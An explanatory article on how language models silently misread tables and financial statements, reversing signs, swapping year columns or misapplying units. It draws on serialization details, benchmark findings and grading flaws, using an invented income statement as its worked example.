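# Silent semantic inversions when language models read tables and spreadsheets

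## How a table carries meaning and what a language model receives

People now use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to read tables as well as prose. An analyst might attach a company's accounts or a workbook of fund data to a prompt and ask how the year went. Sometimes the answer reports a loss as a profit, or last year's figure as this year's. A silent inversion is a reading error of this kind, which reverses or replaces the content of a table in an answer that is well formed, plausible and free of any warning. Financial statements and spreadsheets are especially vulnerable because misreading one sign or column can reverse a conclusion.

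### A number and its surroundings

A figure such as 40 in the middle of a table gets its meaning from the label at the start of its row, the header at the top of its column (often a period, such as a year), a note that gives the unit, and a convention for showing whether the amount is positive or negative. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models answer questions about private equity spreadsheets, gives the example of cell C5, which takes its meaning from the header in C1 and the row label in A5.

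The following table is an invented company's income statement, which compares its earnings with its costs over a period. FY stands for fiscal year, the twelve months that a company's accounts cover.

| In thousands of dollars | FY2025 | FY2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Cost of sales | (900) | (780) |
| **Gross profit** | **300** | **220** |
| Selling expenses | (150) | (90) |
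| Administrative expenses | (190) | (110) |
| **Operating profit or loss** | **(40)** | **20** |

Revenue is what customers paid or owe for the year's sales. Cost of sales is what the goods sold cost the company, and gross profit is the difference. Selling and administrative expenses cover the rest of running the business, and subtracting them from gross profit gives the operating profit or loss. In thousands of dollars, that is 220 − 90 − 110 = 20 for FY2024 and 300 − 150 − 190 = −40 for FY2025, so the company went from an operating profit of $20,000 to an operating loss of $40,000.

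The parentheses around 190 mark an ordinary cost, which the reader subtracts, while those around 40 mark a loss. Parentheses can also mark a credit balance in an account that normally has a debit balance, or an actual expense above its budget, as Averkamp notes in *When do you put parentheses around a number?* ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, describes a typical accounting format for spreadsheets that puts brackets around negative numbers and shows zero as a dash. In that format, a dash alone in a cell means zero, not a minus sign or missing data.

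US Securities and Exchange Commission rules (eCFR) leave much of a financial statement's presentation to the company. Companies can state amounts in whole dollars or in multiples of them. If they use multiples, they can put the unit note under the statement's title, above the money columns, or at "an appropriate point in narrative material", which can be some distance from the number. They must show the currency prominently on the face of the statements. They must also clearly distinguish negative amounts, but they don't have to use parentheses. Minus signs could be lost in conversion before language models existed, and the rules tell preparers to consider the limits of reproduction and microfilming, presumably because a red figure comes out black on a black-and-white copy.

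### Tokens, and three ways in

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. According to OpenAI, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. The model builds its answer from the same set of tokens. As Microsoft describes, it predicts what should come next and selects a token from its vocabulary on that basis. It then repeats the step with the new token added to the sequence. The model generates the number in "an operating loss of $40,000" the same way as the words around it and, unless it runs code, does not copy the number from the cell in a separate step.

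Model families split numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. So 1200, written without a comma, is four tokens for a Qwen model and at least two for a newer Llama.

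A table can reach a model by three routes:

- as text, with the cells written out one after another;
- as an image of the page;
- as a file that the model opens by writing and running code, in which case it receives only what the code prints.

Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, asked models the same questions with each table supplied as Markdown (plain text with vertical bars between the cells), as a picture, or as an uploaded file with no preview in the prompt. Even with intact tables, accuracy depended on how the table was supplied for at least one of the two strongest models. GPT-5.4 answered 81% of questions correctly from text, 70% from the picture and 84% from the file with code, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 86% and 88% on all three.

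Commercial products mix the routes. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes turning every page of a PDF into an image and supplying it alongside the extracted text, typically 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same pairing for PDFs sent through its programming interface, but only text for Word documents. For spreadsheets, the model receives up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, plus a summary and header information written by a model. A total in row 1,200 would not be among the rows passed on. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, instead always opens spreadsheets with Python code, according to *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The same user's workbook can thus take either of two routes, or a third if the user exports it to PDF first, and attaching the file looks the same to the user each time.

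Many makers of spreadsheet assistants publish nothing about this step, but Cheng (2026), who develops one, explains its workings in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*. An early version asked the model which cell ranges it needed and then sent those ranges in full. The newer version first sends an outline that gives the position and data type of each uniform block, any formula its cells share, and the values at its edges. For a sales table with 909 rows of data, the outline holds two values from the top of each column and two from the bottom. The tool sends the rest of a column only if the model requests it. This saves tokens, and Cheng reports that it improves accuracy, but the model first receives a description of the table with nearly all the numbers missing.

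### The statement as one line of text

Serialization is the step that turns a two-dimensional table into the single line of text that a model receives. Here is the income statement as comma-separated text, with each row on its own line and a comma between cells:

```
Income statement,,
In thousands of dollars,,
,FY2025,FY2024
Revenue,1200,1000
Cost of sales,-900,-780
Gross profit,300,220
Selling expenses,-150,-90
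Administrative expenses,-190,-110
Operating profit or loss,-40,20
```

The line breaks show human readers where each row ends, but the model receives them as more characters in the sequence. Ten other figures separate the header FY2025 from its value, −40, and the minus sign marking the loss is one of roughly two hundred characters.

Serializing a clean grid preserves its structure, but the reader has to work it out from position. The −40 is the second entry in its row and FY2025 is the second entry in the header row, so anyone who counts commas can rebuild the table. *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, a 2025 survey that names Markdown as the most common format, holds that serializing a table inherently destroys its structure, which is too strong for a clean grid. *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization* (2026) better describes the difficulty as "serialization friction", in which all the symbols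 remain but the relations between them become less direct.

*Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) tested lookups on the same 256-cell tables written in two ways. One version went row by row under a single header line, and the other went column by column, with each header directly before its values. Each question gave a value in one column and asked for the same row's value in another. On tall tables of 64 rows and 4 columns, models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row version, depending on the model. On wide tables of 4 rows and 64 columns, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column version.

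The wrong answers followed the same pattern. When one of the models answered incorrectly on the wide tables written row by row, it picked a cell from the correct row 69% of the time and from the correct column 4% of the time. On the tall tables written column by column, its wrong answers came from the correct column 77% of the time and from the correct row 7% of the time. Models tend to preserve the relation between cells that are kept together in the text and lose the one that depends on counting positions. Financial statements are usually given to models row by row, so a model is more likely to mistake the column, and therefore the year, than the row.

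These were three small models, with three to four billion parameters each, and the tables held random strings. By contrast, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to find the column with the answers among up to 60 others in comma-separated text, and it copied the answers with near-perfect accuracy at most table widths. Models also seem to keep track of the grid internally. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of the patterns of activity inside a language model, found some that respond to the row number in a Markdown table and others that respond to the column number. A statement with two year columns is probably easy for any current model, but it is less clear that a budget with 36 monthly columns is.

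### What the conversion leaves out

A model can't recover information that was left out of the text, even by counting commas. Ravnik and colleagues documented their conversion step by step, and it is a good example of what they call the industry's standard practice. A script reads each sheet from left to right and top to bottom, takes the last calculated result of every formula, writes an empty string for every empty cell, and joins the sheets into one text file with a heading line before each. It adds no row numbers or column letters, so a model must count rows and columns to identify cell B9 as the source of the −40.

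Merged cells come off badly. When a heading spans several columns, the script finds the text only in the top-left cell and writes the others as blanks. Suppose the invented company adds budget figures and stretches each year over two columns:

```
,FY2025,,FY2024,
,Actual,Budget,Actual,Budget
```

In the workbook, FY2025 is above both Actual and Budget. In the text, it is above Actual only, and the cell above the first Budget is blank. A blank usually belongs to the heading on its left, and it does here, but the model has to infer this. The FinSheet-Bench files contain harder cases. One file has an entry column and an exit column that are both headed "Date", and only the category heading above each one distinguishes them. The same file names each fund once, in a merged cell spanning many rows, and separates the funds by background colour. After conversion, each fund's name appears only in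 its first row, and the colour is lost.

Converting the table to text also removes all other formatting, such as bold, underlining, borders, column widths and indentation. This formatting carries information in financial spreadsheets, where bold type typically marks a subtotal or a section heading, and borders separate the data from notes beside it. Gross profit and operating profit or loss are bold in the printed example because they are calculated from the rows above them. In the text they look like any other row, and a model that adds up the column will count the same money more than once.

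Ravnik and colleagues hold that this loss contributes directly to wrong rows and columns. In their test, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of questions correctly. They think the loss explains the smaller part of the errors, because models did worst on counting, sorting and medians. That division is a judgement from the pattern of scores. They tested only one text format, so nobody can tell from their data how many errors a better conversion would have prevented.

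A number can also look different in the model's input than on the page. Microsoft explains that a number format in Excel changes how a value is displayed but not the stored value, and that one cell can have separate formats for positive, negative and zero amounts. The cell for the FY2025 operating result may therefore hold −40 while the page shows (40). The FinSheet-Bench script copies the stored value, which is why the text above has minus signs where the printed statement has parentheses. It also copies hidden rows and columns.

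The difference between −40 and (40) is harmless as long as the reader knows both conventions. Differences in scale are riskier, because a format can also display 12000 as 12. If the company's accountant entered full dollars and let the format shorten them, the cell holds −40000 and the page still shows (40). The converted text then has −40000 under the line "In thousands of dollars", which, read literally, means a loss of $40 million rather than $40,000.

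Copying the displayed text instead would fix this case but create a problem where a number format marks negative amounts by colour alone. Such a format displays −40 as a red 40, with no brackets or minus sign. The stored value still has its sign and an image of the page still shows the red, but plain text extracted from a PDF of the page contains only "40".

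## What makes a reading error an inversion, and what makes it silent

If the red 40 reaches a model as a plain "40", the model will probably report an operating profit of $40,000, and the sentence will look normal. "Silent semantic inversion" describes such errors, but it isn't an established term, and "semantic inversion" has another use. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) stud ​ies "negation blindness", in which models understand a question but miss the change in meaning when someone negates it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models still repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?". Those models misread a question in prose, whereas a silent inversion is a misreading of the data in a table.

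The closest established term is "data referencing error". *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where a model understands a table's structure but cites a value wrongly or omits one the task requires. The two categories only partly overlap. Inventing a figure is a data referencing error but not an inversion. If a model correctly quotes a loss written as (40) and then calls it a profit, it has made an inversion even though it cited the right cell.

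### The definition

A reading error is an inversion if the answer reverses the table's claim or replaces it with a different one. The error is silent if neither the answer nor the process that produced it signals a fault.

For the invented company, with its $20,000 operating profit in FY2024 and $40,000 loss in FY2025, four misreadings produce four quite ordinary sentences:

| Error | Sentence in the answer | What went wrong |
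|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | "Operating profit doubled to $40,000." | The model read −40 as 40. |
| Column swap | "An operating loss of $40,000 turned into a profit of $20,000." | The model exchanged the two years. |
| Wrong row | "Operating profit was $300,000." | The model took gross profit for operating profit. |
| Wrong unit | "The operating loss was $40 million." | The model read thousands as millions. |

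The sign flip and the column swap turn a bad year into a good one. The wrong row gives a different figure, which in this statement also hides the loss. The wrong unit keeps the loss but makes it a thousand times too large. The digits 40, 20 and 300 all appear in the statement, so a reader who searches for them will find them. Someone who remembers that revenue was $1.2 million would doubt a loss of $40 million, but not if the model had scaled up every figure and also reported revenue of $1.2 billion.

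A signal can be a sentence in the answer, such as a remark that the column headings were ambiguous. It can also come from the software around the model, such as an error message or a failed check on a total. The general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't count, because it appears under both right and wrong answers. Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the whole system. The same sign flip is no longer silent if a program recalculates 300 − 150 − 190 and flags the mismatch. A warning in a log that nobody opens is a borderline case, but it is best counted as a signal because the product could have shown it to the user.

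People make silent inversions too. *Eight of the Worst Spreadsheet Blunders* quotes an account of a letter to shareholders in which the president of the fund company Fidelity explained one. A tax accountant left out the minus sign when copying a $1.3 billion net capital loss from the Magellan fund's correct records into a separate spreadsheet. The spreadsheet treated the loss as a gain, a $2.6 billion error, and Fidelity estimated a year-end distribution of $4.32 per share, then paid none. According to Deseret News' *fidelity says calculation error means no dividend for investors* (1994), the company found the mistake in a normal recalculation.

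### Errors that are something else

A model makes an arithmetic error when it reads the figures correctly but calculates wrongly. For example, it might take 300, 150 and 190 from the FY2025 column, then subtract the last two from the first and get −50 instead of −40. Fidelity called its mistake a calculation error, but the accountant had miscopied a number and the spreadsheet had added correctly.

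Published counts of calculation errors can include errors that aren't arithmetic. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined a contest in which systems had to give a figure as a company filed it and the figure implied by the filing's own relationships. The organisers recorded a calculation error whenever the filed figure was right and the implied one was wrong. Under one of the contest's three rules, the implied figure was the filed figure with the opposite sign in all 110 practice cases, so there was nothing to add up. Beskorovainyi calculated from the published scores that at least 11 of one joint winner's 12 calculation errors, and 12 of the other's 13, fell under that rule. In those cases, the systems had used a wrong fact or a wrong method.

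*TableRoute (2026)* classified a sample of failures on table questions by hand. The largest group was semantic mismatch, at 42%, compared with 17% for computation errors. Semantic mismatch broadly means connecting the question to the wrong columns or values. Some of these failures would be inversions, but the category is too broad to say how many.

An invented figure has no source cell, so a reader who looks in the statement for an invented operating loss of $62,000 won't find it. *FinSAgent (2026)*, which describes a system for answering questions about company filings, puts fabricated numbers and figures from the wrong fiscal period in separate categories. Yang and colleagues put both under "incorrect citation", so their error rates aren't rates of inversion. They also count omissions, and a missing row leads to an inversion only if it changes the claim. For example, a model that overlooks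 the one division that lost money may report that every division was profitable.

Refusals and visible failures aren't silent. An answer that the FY2025 figure is missing may be wrong, but it prompts the user to check the table, as does a blank cell or a garbled row. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction for software that converts document pages into text. It classes an error as critical if it can mislead a reader and major if it leaves a visible gap. Lost accounting parentheses, swapped column headers and a wrong year in a header are critical, while an empty cell that should hold a value is major. The two distinctions differ on a table that is missing altogether, which *ParseBench-2* classes as critical even though most readers would notice it.

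A slanted summary is harder to tell apart from a misreading. If a user asks for an upbeat memo to the board, the model might read the FY2025 loss correctly and then describe the year as one of healthy profits. The memo contradicts the table, but better table reading wouldn't have prevented it. A reader can't distinguish this from a sign flip without evidence beyond the memo, such as an earlier message in which the same model stated the loss correctly.

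### Hard cases

Suppose the company's cash flow statement has a row called "Payments for equipment" with the figure 70. The number is positive, but the label means that $70,000 left the company. A model that reports $70,000 of cash coming in has inverted the claim, even though it copied the number exactly. Listing the item as −70 among the year's cash movements would change the sign but keep the meaning. Positive costs are also normal in the computer-readable filings that Beskorovainyi worked with, where a published rule lists items that shouldn't be negative. A test for inversions therefore has to compare the meaning of the model's answer with the meaning of the table entry, rather than check whether the characters match.

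A grader can mark an answer wrong even though it is not an inversion. *FinChain (2025)*, a test built from generated finance problems, gives an example of a sign error in which GPT-5-mini calculated a change as new minus original and got about −0.123. The reference answer used original minus new. The model broke the test's convention, but a reader who sees its formula can still tell which number was larger.

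A model can also get a right answer from the wrong cells. Asked whether selling expenses rose, it might read the row for administrative expenses, which went from 110 to 190, and answer "yes". Selling expenses did rise, from 90 to 150, so the one-word answer is not an inversion. But if the model adds "from $110,000 to $190,000", that claim is a silent inversion inside a correct answer. It makes sense to judge each claim separately, particularly as Yang and colleagues found that correct answers often accompany referencing errors. Someone may also copy the extra figures into a report, even if the question was only about the direction.

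A model that faithfully reports a wrong table has not made a reading error. After the Fidelity accountant's slip, anyone who read a gain of $1.3 billion from the estimate spreadsheet was reading it correctly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables (2026)* has a useful way to describe such tables. Let E be the set of cells that contain an error a person can verify, and D the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to a given question. The critical cells are those in both sets:

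C = E ∩ D

If someone had typed the FY2025 operating loss as 40, that cell would be critical to a question about operating profit but irrelevant to one about revenue. A good assistant might notice that the rows above it give −40, but an assistant that missed this would have failed to check the source rather than misread it.

Whether an error counts as an inversion depends on which table is treated as the source. Suppose a user supplies a PDF that shows a loss of 40 as a red number, and the conversion to text drops the colour. The model reads its own input correctly, but the user still receives the loss as a profit. It is fairer to compare the output with the document the user supplied, so this is a silent inversion by the system as a whole, even though the colour was lost before the model read anything.

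The definition is least clear for small misreadings. If a model reports revenue of $1,201,000 instead of $1,200,000, it has made a silent error, but calling it an inversion would stretch the term, because the claim is nearly the same and no conclusion changes. A figure from the wrong year is an inversion even if the two years are almost equal and the error does little harm, because the answer presents one year's result as another's. There is no exact point at which a misread digit makes a claim different rather than slightly inaccurate, and any cutoff would depend on how the figure is used.

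### Frequency and severity

A typical accuracy score measures how often answers are right, not how serious the errors are. Suppose two models each score 95% on 100 questions about company accounts. One makes five rounding errors, such as giving an operating margin of −3.3% as −3.4%, while the other reports five losses as profits.

*FinHopper (2026)*, a test of financial agents, instructs its grader to give a final answer one point or none and to ignore format differences such as units. This is sensible when the two answers are "0.04 million" and "40 thousand", but a careless grader could also accept "40 million". *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows (2026)* reports that the official grader for MultiHiertt, a set of questions about financial reports, has problems with signs, units and precision, and that some of the reference answers are wrong.

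Scores based on text similarity can hide a reversal almost completely. Dropping the minus sign from the converted income statement changes one character in about two hundred, so a character-by-character comparison would still score it above 99%. Doulcet and colleagues found a similar problem on a page where one converter had invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave 98.6 out of 100 both to that output and to one without the invented table, while their severity-based score gave the two 58.7 and 100. They work for LlamaIndex, whose own converter produced the better output and leads their ranking, but the older measure clearly failed to distinguish the two outputs either way.

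Breaking errors down by type helps only if the types are narrow enough to separate inversions from other errors. *FinanceReasoning (2025)* groups sign correctness with unit conversion and significant digits under calculation, so a reversed result and a missing decimal place are counted together. FinChain counts sign errors separately, and they made up only 2 of GPT-5-mini's 39 wrong answers, so a developer who fixed the most common errors first would get to them late.

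Accountants have long approached this problem through materiality, which is whether an error would matter to a reasonable person relying on the accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) allows a threshold such as 5% as a first step, but not as a substitute for considering the circumstances. A small misstatement may be material if it "changes a loss into income or vice versa" or masks a change in earnings. If the invented company had lost only $1,000, a sign flip would change its result by $2,000, less than 0.2% of revenue, but would still turn the loss into income.

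Some AI tests now grade errors by severity, though they rank them differently. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency (2025)* scores numerical accuracy from 0 to 5. An answer with a rounding slip gets 4 points, one with a unit mistake gets 3, and one that attributes one company's figures to another gets 1. Doulcet and colleagues put rounded values and dropped units on the same middle level of severity, below lost signs, and say that their levels are expert judgement. *AgenticFinBench (2026)* is closer to the accountants' approach, because the penalty depends on how the error affects the answer. It deducts 3 points if the error doesn't weaken what the question asks for and 12 if it weakens a substantive fact, explanation or comparison.

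*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) shows that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had other models score each answer's error severity from 0 to 4, with human raters checking a sample. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%. In Wang's fitted curves for the more serious errors, raising the severity threshold by one point cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek's errors become rarer much more slowly as severity increases. The questions weren't about tables, and the scale's top scores are reserved for fabrication, so a sign flip would probably rank below an invented court case however much it harmed the user. Comparable figures for table reading are scarce because, as Yang and colleagues point out, its benchmarks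 still score almost only the final answer.

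## Sign, unit and scale errors

A model can read every digit of a figure correctly and still get its sign or unit wrong. The bracket, minus sign or note that shows them is often outside the number, and accountants use several conflicting conventions.

### How a sign gets lost

The simplest sign errors occur when a table is converted to text. The invented company's printed statement shows the FY2025 operating loss as (40), and software that turns this text into a number may keep only the digits, giving 40 instead of −40. *The Silent Failures in Financial Document Extraction* (Sid and Ritvik, 2026) describes bracketed negatives as the most common example of formatting that changes a number's meaning. It adds that one document can use brackets in some tables and minus signs in others. Sid and Ritvik write for Pulse, which sells extraction software, and give no counts.

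A converter can also separate a minus sign from its number. If it splits "− 40" into two cells, the first holds only a dash, which means zero in the usual accounting format, and the second holds a positive 40. Converters can also add a minus sign to a positive value, which Doulcet and colleagues list as a critical error for tables. This can happen, for example, when a converter mistakes a nearby dash or bracket for part of the number.

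Row labels can also cause sign errors. If the company's row is labelled "Operating loss", the figure beside it might be a plain 40, since the word "loss" already gives the direction. A model that shortens the label to "operating result" then turns the loss into a profit. Other companies print (40) beside the same label, and a reader who treats the word and the brackets as negatives that cancel also mistakes the loss for a profit.

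XBRL International, which maintains the XBRL format for computer-readable accounts, gives an example of an interest expense printed as (437) in a section called "Other income". The brackets mark an ordinary cost, so the company had an expense of $437 million, not minus $437 million.

Changes in receivables, the money that customers owe, are harder still. Many cash flow statements start from the year's profit and adjust it wherever profit and cash differ. If customers owed the company $100,000 at the start of the year and $130,000 at the end, $30,000 of its sales have not yet brought in cash, so the statement subtracts 30. The row often looks like this:

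```
(Increase) decrease in receivables    (30)
```

The brackets around "Increase" match those around the number, so receivables rose. A model that skips the bracketed word will report that they fell by $30,000. *FinMaster* (2025), a test of accounting and auditing tasks, lists a related mistake in which one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models treated the purchase of a fixed asset as cash coming in.

Exports from accounting software can reverse a whole statement. Bookkeepers record each transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Expenses are normally debits and income is normally a credit, and some exports show debits as positive numbers and credits as negative ones. In such an export, the company's FY2025 figures would be:

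```
Revenue,-1200
Cost of sales,900
Selling expenses,150
Administrative expenses,190
Result,40
```

The result is the sum of the four lines above it. A positive 40 is a loss because expenses exceeded income, and the FY2024 profit would appear as −20. Every sign is correct under this convention, but the negative revenue is the only clue to it in the file. People also find this confusing, and XBRL International advises against using debit and credit labels as the main way to decide a sign.

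Even a model that reads every figure correctly can drop the minus sign when it calculates. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) tested pretrained models on subtractions with negative results. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B got 97% right when the minus sign was ignored and under 1% when it counted. A model that makes this error on 300 − 150 − 190, in thousands of dollars, reports a $40,000 loss as a profit. Llama-3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models probably do much better.

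### Units, percentages and separators

The note "In thousands of dollars" appears once but covers every amount below it, so a model has to apply it to each figure. Many financial statements add an exception, such as "in millions, except per share amounts". A model that overlooks the exception could report earnings of $2.10 per share as $2.1 million per share.

A model that gets the unit wrong for a whole financial statement still keeps the ratios right, but mixing two units does more damage. If a company reports revenue of 1,200 in thousands and a competitor reports 3 in millions, the company's revenue looks 400 times as large as the competitor's when it is less than half.

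Percentages can also cause unit errors. The company's gross profit rose from 22% of revenue to 25%, an increase of 3 percentage points, or 13.6% in relative terms. "Gross margin rose 3%" would mean an increase from 22% to about 22.7%. Analysts also use basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so the same increase is 300 basis points. A spreadsheet cell that displays 25% normally stores 0.25. If a script copies the stored value, a careless reader could mistake it for 0.25%.

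Decimal and thousands separators also differ by country. In a German report, 1.200 means twelve hundred and 1,200 means one and a fifth, while in an American report the reverse is true. A number with both separators, such as 1.200,50, shows which convention applies, but 1.200 alone does not, and a wrong guess is off by a factor of a thousand. In a comma-separated file, 1,200 also splits into two cells, 1 and 200, unless the software puts quotation marks around it, and every later figure in the row moves one column to the right.

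### What researchers have measured

TAT-QA, a 2021 set of questions about company reports, scored the scale of an answer, such as thousand, million or percent, separately from the number. Developers could therefore distinguish a system that found the wrong cell from one that found the right cell but misread its unit.

Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tested signs directly. They gave ten models a table and a sentence, and each model had to decide whether the table supported or contradicted the sentence. The researchers then changed the numbers in the sentences, and 3,316 of these changed sentences involved negative numbers. In one version, they wrote the minus sign as a word, which leaves the meaning intact. In the other, they removed it, so that a monthly result of −5 million dollars became 5 million. These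 are some of the accuracy scores:

| Model | Minus sign written as a word | Minus sign removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| TAPEX, a model built for tables | 98% | 3% |
| PaLM 2, two examples in the prompt | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | 92% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 89% | 87% |

The first three may be almost unable to detect a missing minus sign, or they may favour the answer "supported". If most of the original sentences were true, a model that always answered "supported" would score close to 100% in the first column and close to 0% in the second, which is nearly what TAPEX did. Akhtar and colleagues warn that some models may favour one answer. The difference matters little to a user, because either kind of model would accept a sentence that reports a loss as a profit. GPT-3.5 without examples is the exception, and its result shows that a model of that period could do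 the task.

The paper's main table also includes a percentage that is easy to misread. When the researchers removed the minus signs, accuracy for GPT-3.5 with examples fell from 88% to 32%. The table gives the change as −63.64, which is the percentage fall relative to the starting score, while the fall in percentage points is 56.

The same study tested wrong units, such as a height of 1.85 metres changed to 1.85 kilograms or 5.2 feet. The seven models that the researchers had trained on the task lost an average of 42% of their starting accuracy. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) later tested 49 open models on pairs of sentences, none of them from financial accounts. In one pair, a hoard weighed 285 kilograms in one sentence and 285 grams in the other. Most models were fair to good at recognising agreement but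 struggled to recognise contradictions. Extra training in mathematics helped with arithmetic but not with comparing numbers or converting formats and units.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to count sign flips separately for models that answer questions about financial statements. The closest is *FinChain*'s small count of sign errors, which comes from generated finance problems rather than real tables. *FinanceReasoning* includes sign and unit errors in its calculation category, which accounts for 32 of 80 failures by the model DeepSeek-R1. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on US company filings, has a separate class for confusing millions with billions, but groups confusion between percentages and basis points with rounding mistakes.

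Results from Daloopa, a company that sells financial data, put a rough upper limit on how often ChatGPT makes sign and unit errors. For *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, Daloopa asked several chatbots 500 questions with single-number answers. ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) made 76 errors in a category that combines sign errors, heavy rounding, misplaced decimal points and misplaced separators. Most were probably rounding errors, because its accuracy rose from 64% to 76% when Daloopa allowed a difference of 1%, and a sign flip would still be marked wrong. With an allowance of 20%, its accuracy was 89.5%. Sign flips and thousandfold unit errors can therefore make up at most about a tenth of its answers, and probably far less, because the remaining errors also include figures from the wrong line or year.

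Unit errors are better measured, although only for small models. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters on 1,000 questions about 90 filings by 45 large US companies. Each model received three pages and had to return the number, its scale, the page and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked whether the quotation was on the page and contained the number.

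Among answers to questions that the pages could answer, 944 were wrong but passed every check. In 57% of these, the model had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit. Another 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line, and 13% were the wrong item. The scale and unit errors total roughly 540, or about 6% of all answers to those questions, not counting those that failed the checks. A quotation can't reveal such an error, because "Operating profit or loss (40) 20" contains the number 40 whether the model reports it in thousands or millions.

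Missing units explain few of these errors. Only 30 questions had no unit on the page, and leaving them out lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%. Nandula sorted the errors with fixed rules and did not do the planned manual check of the categories, so the exact split is less certain than the overall pattern. When models reasoned at length before answering, wrong answers that passed the checks fell from 36 to 16 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 should make fewer such errors, but nobody has published the same breakdown for them.

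Some scale errors are smaller than a factor of a thousand. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) gives an example where the prompt specified units of 10,000 yuan. The company's working capital was −19,368.16 in that unit, and a small model answered −1,936.82. It also made retained earnings and invested capital about ten times too small. The minus sign was right and the three figures were roughly in proportion, so nothing in the answer looked odd.

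### The same mistakes in company filings

People make sign errors in financial data often enough that regulators have written about them. US companies file their accounts as a readable document and as XBRL data, in which every figure has a tag that defines it. The tag for interest expense calls for a positive number, even if the printed statement shows it in brackets, as (437). The SEC's *Staff Observations From Review of Interactive Data Financial Statements* (2010) noted that some companies were entering negative values just to make brackets appear around the numbers.

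The SEC's 2011 *Staff Observations* called wrongly entered negative values "one of the most common errors filers make". The staff surveyed all the XBRL filings from the first two months of that year and found some companies reporting negative revenue and slightly more reporting a negative number of shares issued. They also found wrong units, such as amounts of oil or gas entered as plain numbers. They published no error rate, so their findings can't be compared with the language models' results.

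The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, the American XBRL organisation, publishes automatic checks for filings. XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) sets out a rule that flags a negative number for any item on a list, such as accrued liabilities of −400,000. The list now covers thousands of items, according to XBRL US, but the committee has repeatedly had to remove some. It removed "other income" because an insurer may include investment losses there, and "severance costs" because a company can reverse an earlier estimate. If specialists with a written definition of every item needed years to settle which ones can be negative, it's not surprising that a model with only a row label sometimes guesses wrong.

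The rule also can't detect a missing minus sign, only one that shouldn't be there, so a net loss entered as a positive number would pass. Other checks can catch some of these errors by recalculating totals.

### Graders that ignore signs and units

Nandula took the correct answers from XBRL tags but did not grade the sign, because companies display negative values inconsistently. This avoids penalizing a model for copying (437) as −437, but it also gives full credit to a model that reports an operating loss as a profit of the same size. The accuracy figures, which range from 17% to 83% in the basic setup, therefore count an unknown number of sign flips as correct.

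A grader can also make the opposite mistake and mark a correct answer wrong. MultiHiertt's official grader removes the minus sign from an answer before comparing it with the reference. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* gives an example from the 2016 annual report of Arconic, a metals company, in which the pension items add up to −39, matching the reference answer. The grader changed a model's −39 to 39 and marked it wrong. After fixing this, the researchers checked the answers against the original reports, and the share they judged correct rose from 30% to 83%. The 30% already included the sign fix, so none of the increase comes from it, but the increase shows that a raw score can be a poor measure of how well a model reads a table.

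It is sometimes reasonable to ignore a sign. If the question is how far operating profit fell, 60 and −60 can both be right. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents look up company figures, lets the grader accept either sign in questions about a direction of change if the context makes the direction clear. For other mismatches, it instructs the grader to note differences such as "opposite sign" or "1000x difference". Tallying the "opposite sign" notes would be an easy way to get the missing count of sign flips.

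Grading rules differ even more on units. Suppose the question is "What was the FY2025 operating loss, in thousands of dollars?" and the model answers "$40,000". The grading instructions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) require the final answer to be in the requested unit, so this answer fails. *FinLFQA* (2025), which tests longer financial answers, converts all amounts to a common scale first and would accept it. *Mint-Agent* (2026) also accepts equivalent formats, and it lets the model omit the unit if the question specifies one. A bare "40" would therefore pass, even if the model copied it from a table in thousands without taking the scale into account. Two models that read tables equally well could get quite different scores on these tests.

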